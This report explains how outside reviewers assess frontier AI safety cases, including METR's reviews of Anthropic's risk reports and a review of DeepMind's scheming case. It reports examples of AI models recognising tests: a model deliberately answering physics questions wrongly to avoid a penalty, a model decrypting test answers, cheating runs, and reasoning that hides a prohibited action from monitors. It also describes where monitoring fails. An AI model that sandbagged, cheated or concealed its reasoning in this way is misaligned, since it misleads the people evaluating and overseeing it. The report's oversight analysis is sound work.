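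If the developer had used large budgets, good tools and repeated attempts, a dangerous model might have scored low only 10% of the time. The same low score would then have a ratio of 9.5 and raise the probability to about 97%. Before looking at any scores, the reviewer can ask whether the test would have revealed a dangerous model.

The figures here are guesses, and real ones would often be little better. In their review of DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues instead rated the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong support for the claim to evidence against it. They considered the probabilities too subjective, and the test results overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. Two members of the team found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, though its outputs weren't directly useful. In a two-day review, it's worth asking the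 question but probably not calculating the ratio.

Barrett and colleagues also separated three questions that are usually hard to distinguish in a single score. They rated DeepMind's evidence as weaker for claims about real use than for claims about test performance.

The first question is whether the test measures the ability in the claim. In the hacking example, solving a puzzle alone is different from helping a novice, and more runs will not resolve that difference. A separate question, which most of the six checks address, is whether the result is robust. The 22% was not, since it nearly doubled with corrections and a larger budget.

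It can also be hard to tell whether a robust result carries over to real use. In the airline test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal main scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer kept pressing for an exception to the rules. For the hacking claim, the reviewer might ask whether real users will have tools, time or specialist knowledge that the tested model lacked.

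A developer may answer one of these questions well and offer that as an answer to all three. For example, running the same puzzles 20 times makes the score more reliable but doesn't show that they are the right puzzles.

### When the model may recognise the test

A model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a model that worked out it was in a test and decrypted the answers. For an inability claim, deliberate failure is much worse than an inflated score, because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

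The easiest check is to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested or plans to underperform. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check works only while models write down what they are considering. In AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder.

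A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. The models brought up the possibility of a test in 12.7% to 36.3% of cases, but could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked them to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar finding from Anthropic. That model mentioned being tested less than its predecessor did, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell anyway. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer both how often the model mentions being tested and how well it can tell tests from real use.

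Testers can also make the test harder to recognise, for example by building tasks from real work and removing obvious giveaways. To check whether this worked, they can ask the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 at this on agentic tasks, according to The Decoder, so the tests in that study were easy for it to recognise. A score near chance would be reassuring, but only about the features that this model noticed when asked.

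Another possible sign of deliberate underperformance is a model failing easy puzzles while solving hard ones. Faulty puzzles can produce the same pattern, so the reviewer would have to read the transcripts to find the cause. Rerunning the test with better tools helps if the model was really struggling, but a model that is deliberately underperforming can still do so with those tools.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem mainly for clean results, since solving a task without cheating still shows ability. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer would expect a clean result from a safe model, but also from a dangerous one that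 behaves well when it recognises a test, so the likelihood ratio may be close to one. A reviewer who can't tell the two apart can report only that the model didn't show the ability in tests it may have recognised.

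## What outside reviews of AI safety cases examined and found

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case in April 2026. The closest comparable work they knew of was METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Barrett's team worked from a published paper and had little contact with DeepMind, whereas METR could read unpublished material and question Anthropic's staff. Barrett's team found large gaps in DeepMind's argument. METR also found gaps, but in its first three reviews it still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

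### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case, or roughly four person-months in total. Some of them had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top claim before they began, and could comment on a draft of their review near the end.

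Each member of the team read the paper alone and listed concerns. The group then found that the paper left several basic questions unclear. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or written it purely as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, a harsh standard for a research paper. They also praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

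DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the best humans to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these. If a model could cause severe harm with neither ability, none of the test results would support the conclusion, even though the case relies heavily on them and a reviewer might start with them.

The premise about stealth depends on DeepMind's assumption that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as the most skilled humans to cause it. DeepMind described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

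The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two good ones, in which one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

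The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed, but they do show that ordinary oversight can let through a single very damaging change. That casts doubt on the premise. How much doubt depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind did not define. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Only CrowdStrike meets that definition. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and by that standard it could argue that neither example counts. The examples are therefore strong evidence against the premise as written, but they would be weaker if DeepMind meant severe harm in that sense.

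The other half of the premise was that a model would need at least basic situational awareness, and DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus for this. The reviewers thought the papers showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the right minimum.

The team then rated the tests themselves. The stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The situational awareness tests got the same two ratings. DeepMind's conclusion is about real use, so it depends on the weakly supported claims.

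Even a sound version of the case might not have lasted long. It relied on the model lacking the skills behind stealth and situational awareness, but many of those skills also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve them. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

The reviewers could see much of this early on. But without closer contact, they couldn't simply return the case, so they themselves wrote the missing system description and analysis of routes to harm. They learned a lot about the system this way, but it took time they could have spent testing DeepMind's evidence.

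### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the safety case by trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Leveson recommends this approach to counter confirmation bias in those who write safety cases. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising into structured arguments.

One review argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that Gemini lacked situational awareness and stealth abilities, because the situational awareness tests were narrow and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. It also objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model had done its best. Probably no developer could prove this, so a reviewer who makes this objection should say what lesser evidence would be enough.

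Another counter-case concerned human oversight. DeepMind had compared the model to an employee, but a model works much faster, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. People may not have time to review everything it produces, and they also get tired and come to trust automated systems too much. DeepMind had not described its oversight in enough detail for anyone to judge how much these differences mattered. This looks like the most damaging of the three counter-cases, because it undermines the premise that made the stealth tests important, and better test scores wouldn't answer it.

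The last counter-case was that product tests alone are never enough for a dangerous system. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence of how the company designed the product and how it manages safety. The team identified four ways a case without such evidence could fail. Asking for this evidence is reasonable, but doing so would count against nearly every AI safety case so far. The objection is more useful to someone writing the rules for safety cases than to someone deciding about one model.

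The team also listed formal faults, such as undefined terms and an incomplete top claim. DeepMind could fix many of these by rewriting a few sentences, but it could answer the oversight counter-case only by describing its actual controls and giving evidence that they work. A developer can look thorough by answering a long list of doubts one at a time while leaving the most important one unanswered. A counter-case makes that harder because the reviewer has already shown how the doubts combine to defeat the conclusion.

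### METR's grading scale and the pilot review

METR grades the major claims in a risk report on adequacy of information and analytical rigor. The first means that the developer has presented its evidence clearly and left no doubts that a little more information could settle. The second means that the reasoning supports the claim.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | There are no issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the key conclusion |
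| Significant issue ("non-critical" in 2025) | At least one issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | At least one issue is severe enough to make the reviewer significantly disagree with the key conclusion |

METR also states separately whether it agrees with each claim, and it may use evidence from outside the report to decide, which mattered a great deal in May 2026.

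METR first used the scale in 2025 on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. Their general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

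METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, saw sample data from Anthropic's tests, and had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist. It agreed with the report's overall conclusion and with all nine claims about particular routes to sabotage. It mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. It did not fully agree because it doubted that the model's written reasoning would always reveal a bad motive.

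The most useful discovery came from the checklist. Training a model on how its written reasoning looks may make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked what this answer was based on, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR thus learned, just by asking, that a cooperative developer's written assurance on a central matter had probably been wrong.

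METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but managed to interview only one. That person's account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers. One interview is a weak check, and an employee who shared a misunderstanding with the people who wrote the answers would have confirmed it. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

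A draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report before the report or the review came out.

### The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, METR began reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It finished a first review in two weeks. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version in March. METR again had the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and it asked for more information on over two dozen points.

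METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers eight routes to catastrophe and four general claims. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It most doubted the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations meant to find them. METR marked its view as "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise many of the assessment's artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, while measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

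The doubt also affected other parts of the argument. METR only mostly agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight routes, because Anthropic's reasoning on all three relied on the same alignment assessment. A reader who looked at the routes separately would have missed that these three modest reservations were one larger reservation about a shared assumption.

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

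During the review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse than reported at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. This was good news about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. Dallas advises nuclear inspectors to draw the same inference from a weakness in a sample, and the inference is just as sound when correcting the error favours the developer.

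Anthropic had listed the claims that would decide whether its conclusions also applied to future models. METR thought the list should also have included the claim that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic had included this claim in the 2025 report, so METR could find the omission by comparing the two lists. Any reviewer of a second safety case can make the same comparison in a few minutes.

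The revision removed two significant and six minor issues. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, found a significant issue with the claim that Anthropic's normal training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR pointed out that bad goals could also come from earlier stages of training. The March review rated the claim's rigor "sufficient". Anthropic sent the new version only about a week after receiving METR's draft, so it probably improved the argument more than the evidence.

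METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the February one, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. The recommendation has much the same effect as ONR's rule that a rating does not rise when the company makes improvements after the regulator intervenes.

### A conclusion based on 16 answers

METR next reviewed a different argument about the same model. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, deals with the danger that AI could take over scientific research and speed it up faster than people could manage. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

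METR started work on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14, and delivered the finished reviews on April 27. It saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and details of how Anthropic followed up with survey participants.

Anthropic had not marked any claims as especially important, so METR chose five that it thought held up the argument.

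| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issue | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issue | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issue | Sufficient | Agree |
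| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its future reports must be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |

The second row shows why it helps for reviewers to choose the claims themselves. The claim in that row is an inference, which a reader could easily pass over as a linking sentence. METR graded it separately, which showed that METR accepted the claim before it and the conclusion after it but was not sure that the conclusion followed from the claim.

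METR had two objections to that inference. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed a model would automate AI research first. METR thought this was likely correct but wanted an argument for it, and acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to investigate fields such as biology or cybersecurity in depth. Second, METR noted that research could speed up enormously without full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, the danger could arise even though Anthropic's claim was still true.

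The evidence for the first row came mainly from one survey. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to find its limits, so the company asked 16 staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. A model that couldn't do that job surely couldn't automate all of AI research. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

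The lowest answer participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it and been right, the survey would have supported only a claim that the chance was under one half, while Anthropic needed to show that the risk was very low. That result would be about as probable if the chance were just under one half as if it were very low, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the result would give little evidence for either.

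Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. According to METR's March review, three said the model would probably meet the threshold and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted the five by direct message and reported that the respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

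Following up was sensible, because people do misread survey questions. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. A check like this can only make the result look safer. Even if Anthropic had time for only five conversations, it could have picked people from both groups.

One of the five never directly gave the answer that Anthropic attributed to all five. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be right but doesn't justify counting a missing answer as a "no". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The inaccurate sentence had remained in the report after Anthropic's internal review.

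METR had smaller complaints about the wording. Participants could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged people to play down what the model could do. METR also doubted that participants could judge the matter well even with a neutral survey, because its own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

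The review recommended that the survey use a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. It also recommended that Anthropic track other signs of acceleration, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient. All of this would be cheap compared with training a model, and the survey changes would take very little work.

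METR again wrote two versions of its review. In the original, METR recorded a significant issue under adequacy of information because of the miscounted answer. In the updated version, the source of the table above, METR dropped the issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR recommends the original to readers.

### When the conclusion seems right and the evidence is inadequate

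METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of science.

A reviewer in this position should give two verdicts, one on whether the conclusion is probably true and one on whether the developer has shown it. METR did this clearly in its summary, but its grades are less clear because an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Once outside evidence had settled the conclusion, no flaw in Anthropic's argument could be critical. METR acknowledged that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have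 graded some issues as critical. A reader who sees only "significant issue" could therefore overestimate the argument. Adding a column to the table that states whether the developer's evidence would be enough by itself would solve this.

The right decision also depends on when the review takes place. A reviewer who received the same report before release should have returned it and asked for better evidence, because there would have been no record of public use to rely on. After release, months of public use can justify leaving a model on the market. Withdrawing a model that is probably safe would usually be a disproportionate response to a poor safety case, so the reviewer could accept continued use and set a date for a rewritten case.

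Outside evidence also needs checking. METR's tests are direct evidence about the model's abilities. The lack of public reports of success is good evidence in fields where many outsiders were trying to use the model, since somebody would probably have announced one. It is weaker evidence about AI research inside a company, which might keep a breakthrough to itself for months. The Nimrod's safety case had a similar problem, because 30 years of mostly successful flying made a poor argument look acceptable.

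The reviewer should also be careful about using its own evidence to fill the gap. If the conclusion is believable because of METR's tests, then METR has supplied part of the safety case, and nobody outside METR has reviewed that part. The developer should add the evidence to its own case, explain why it is enough, and take responsibility for it. Otherwise the developer may reuse the old argument for its next model, to which the reviewer's evidence does not apply.

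This criticism matters even though the answer was right, because a weak argument can support the same reassuring conclusion even when it is wrong. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 45% does little harm while models are far from the threshold, but six months later Anthropic's models were much closer to a threshold.

### Reviews since May 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, had 186 pages and covered February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less conviction than before, according to the commentary.

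Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only that report can test its reasoning and notice omissions, but can't check a summary against the underlying questions, as METR had done with the survey.

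A few days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. METR used this kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is about six person-months, one and a half times as much as the DeepMind review.

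The result was METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The dispute was partly about the size of the speed-up from AI, which Anthropic's public report described as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than double" is accurate for that figure, but "about double" would have been more informative.

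METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation gave 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could say confidently whether the true figure was above or below two. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, a developer that cannot tell whether it has crossed it has good reason to act as if it has.

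In both the May and November reviews, METR found that Anthropic had summarised uncertain evidence in a short public sentence that left out the uncertainty. METR discovered this by comparing each sentence with the material it summarised. If the developer shares that material, a reviewer could make the same comparison in a day for the summary sentence supporting every claim the safety case depends on.

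Readers of the November work can't repeat most of the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

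### The reviews compared

The table leaves out the lightweight review of the misalignment section.

| Safety case and date of review | Time | Access | Claims examined | Most serious finding | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers and one interview | Nine routes to harm and three general claims | Training pressure on the model's written reasoning may not have been negligible | Anthropic revised the report, but the models were already in use |
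| Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Three weeks | Unredacted report, internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Eight routes to harm and four general claims | The alignment assessment might miss hidden goals, which weakened three routes | Anthropic revised the report, but the model was already public |
| DeepMind's scheming inability case, April 2026 | Four person-months over three months | Published paper and brief contact | The whole argument, especially the need for stealth and situational awareness | Severe harm may not require top human-level stealth | The model was already in use, and it is unclear whether the case had supported any decision |
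| Anthropic's automated research section, May 2026 | Seven weeks | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and an internal review | Five claims that the reviewer chose | The main survey could not show that the risk was very low | The reviewer expected Anthropic to correct its summary, but the model was already public |
| Anthropic's automated research section, November 2026 | About six person-months over eleven weeks, including a wider study | Private report, extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Whether risk was low and whether models had crossed the early warning threshold | The models had plausibly crossed the threshold | The finding came more than three months after the date it referred to |

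None of these reviews came in time to stop the developer from starting to use a model. Their clearest effect was that Anthropic corrected the documents several times. The November review could still influence how Anthropic treats later models.

The table can't show which team was better at finding faults, because the teams asked different questions. Barrett's team asked whether DeepMind's published argument would justify a high-stakes deployment. METR asked whether Anthropic's conclusions were true, and could use whatever it knew to decide. DeepMind's case might have fared better under METR's method, and Anthropic's reports worse under Barrett's. We could compare the teams only if both reviewed the same case.

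Nobody has measured what these reviews missed, but the staff survey gives a small hint. In its March review, METR recorded a single minor issue with the survey, noting that Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on participants. It also judged the survey too weak to set a limit on the model's abilities. METR reported the 50% option and the missing answer only in the May review, after seeing the questions. A reader of the summary could not have seen these faults, and other evidence that METR knew only from summaries may have similar ones.

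METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* later disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, and retroactively worsened the company's rating for known types of these weapons. METR can't be blamed for missing a problem outside its scope, but anyone who took its agreement about automated research as approval of the whole February report would have been mistaken.

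The absence of a catastrophe since these reviews is very weak evidence that they were accurate. If METR had accepted an estimate of 0.1% risk a year when the true risk was 1%, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe that year.

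## Fitting the review to release dates, access and legal powers

An offshore operator can't start work until the regulator accepts its safety case, so any delay costs the operator money. An AI developer can usually release its model before a reviewer has finished, so the reviewer's time and access depend mostly on what the developer agrees to.

### How long reviewers get

METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April 2026, and the model was already public. A government tester who wants to finish before release is likely to have less time. The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some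 industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

METR's dates give a rough idea of what a reviewer could do in each of these periods.

| Days available | Origin of the limit | Where METR's review stood by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Some industry officials | METR had not yet sent Anthropic its list of disagreements |
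| 30 | The signed order | METR had sent the list (day 19) but not a draft (day 39) |
| 90 | The earlier draft, and NOPSEMA's limit for a new offshore case | METR had finished (day 52) |

These are calendar days, and METR may have spent some of them on other work. But METR was reviewing only one section of one report, and it accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A reviewer with 30 days before release would have had the same objections and much less reason to set them aside.

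The American order also covers less than a safety case does. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, not claims about biological weapons or scheming. The 30 days come just before the developer shares the model with partners, and by then its own staff may have been using it for months. DeepMind's claim about the internal use of Gemini would have needed a much earlier review.

Britain has no fixed period. Developers share models with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, so they decide how long it gets.

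### What each body can demand

No law in Britain or the United States requires a developer to get a reviewer's approval of its safety case before releasing a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute can't even compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could give it that power.

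This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. It then emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure US systems first, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration reversed course in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

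Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the first news of the request and the news of its reversal. Jones's article about Mythos 5.1 had appeared 15 days before that. Even 17 days would have taken up all of a two-week test.

The institute was also short of capacity for part of this time because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a hacking test. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A developer with a September release date could have offered full access and still not received the highest-risk cyber tests.

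The American order does not, by its own terms, authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies must consult NIST, the standards body that houses CAISI, but the order gives CAISI no role of its own. The tests are classified, so developers can't easily prepare for them, but people outside government can't easily criticise them either. The government finalised the wider testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

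Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government nevertheless used other means earlier in 2026 to block Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. But a reviewer can't rely on this kind of intervention, because no procedure connects a poor safety case to a refusal.

Six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, also signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, describes the accord as self-regulatory and centred on independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing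 their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Under those deadlines, an auditor could arrive a month before the company has standards to audit. That might be useful, because the auditor could point out a vague standard before the company adopts it. It could also leave the auditor with little to do except help write the standards and then judge its own work.

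The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need its approval before release, but they can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and to use outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

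California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. So far the state has few ways to do that, since SB 53 gives it no right to test models and doesn't require outside audits. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

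SB 53 helps reviewers in one way. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a legal reason to be careful about what they publish. An offshore operator has a similar reason not to exaggerate a valve's speed, but an inspector can time a valve much more easily than anyone can check a claim about a model's goals.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar framework.

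| Arrangement | What outsiders can require | Approval needed before release? | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | No | None |
| US executive order | Nothing, although developers may offer up to 30 days' access | No | None under the order |
| White House accord | Nothing by law, although each company has promised to hire an auditor | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Documents and access to the model | No | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
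| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports, and notice of incidents | No | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No | Fines |

### Which claims each level of access allows a reviewer to test

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for telling readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. They recommend the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. The upper two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

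The levels differ in what the auditor can see, and this limits which key claims they can test. The last two columns below are a rough interpretation of what each kind of access would allow.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Claims the auditor could test | Claims the auditor would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own information, about a particular system | Whether the tests drew out the model's full ability, and whether a proxy task resembles the real danger | Whether the company oversees the model internally as it describes |
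| 2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements and a view of the whole company | Whether the tested version is the released one, and whether oversight and safeguards work in practice | Whether systems outside the sample have the same faults |
| 3 | Few assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | Whether the list of routes to harm covers everything the company does with its models | Whether the company has deliberately concealed something |
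| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Whether the records are complete and genuine | Very little of what the company says |

A reviewer who has only the published safety case has less access than any of these levels provides, but can still test the case's logic. Without special access, Barrett's team found that DeepMind's premise about stealth was weak, but they couldn't learn how DeepMind's oversight worked.

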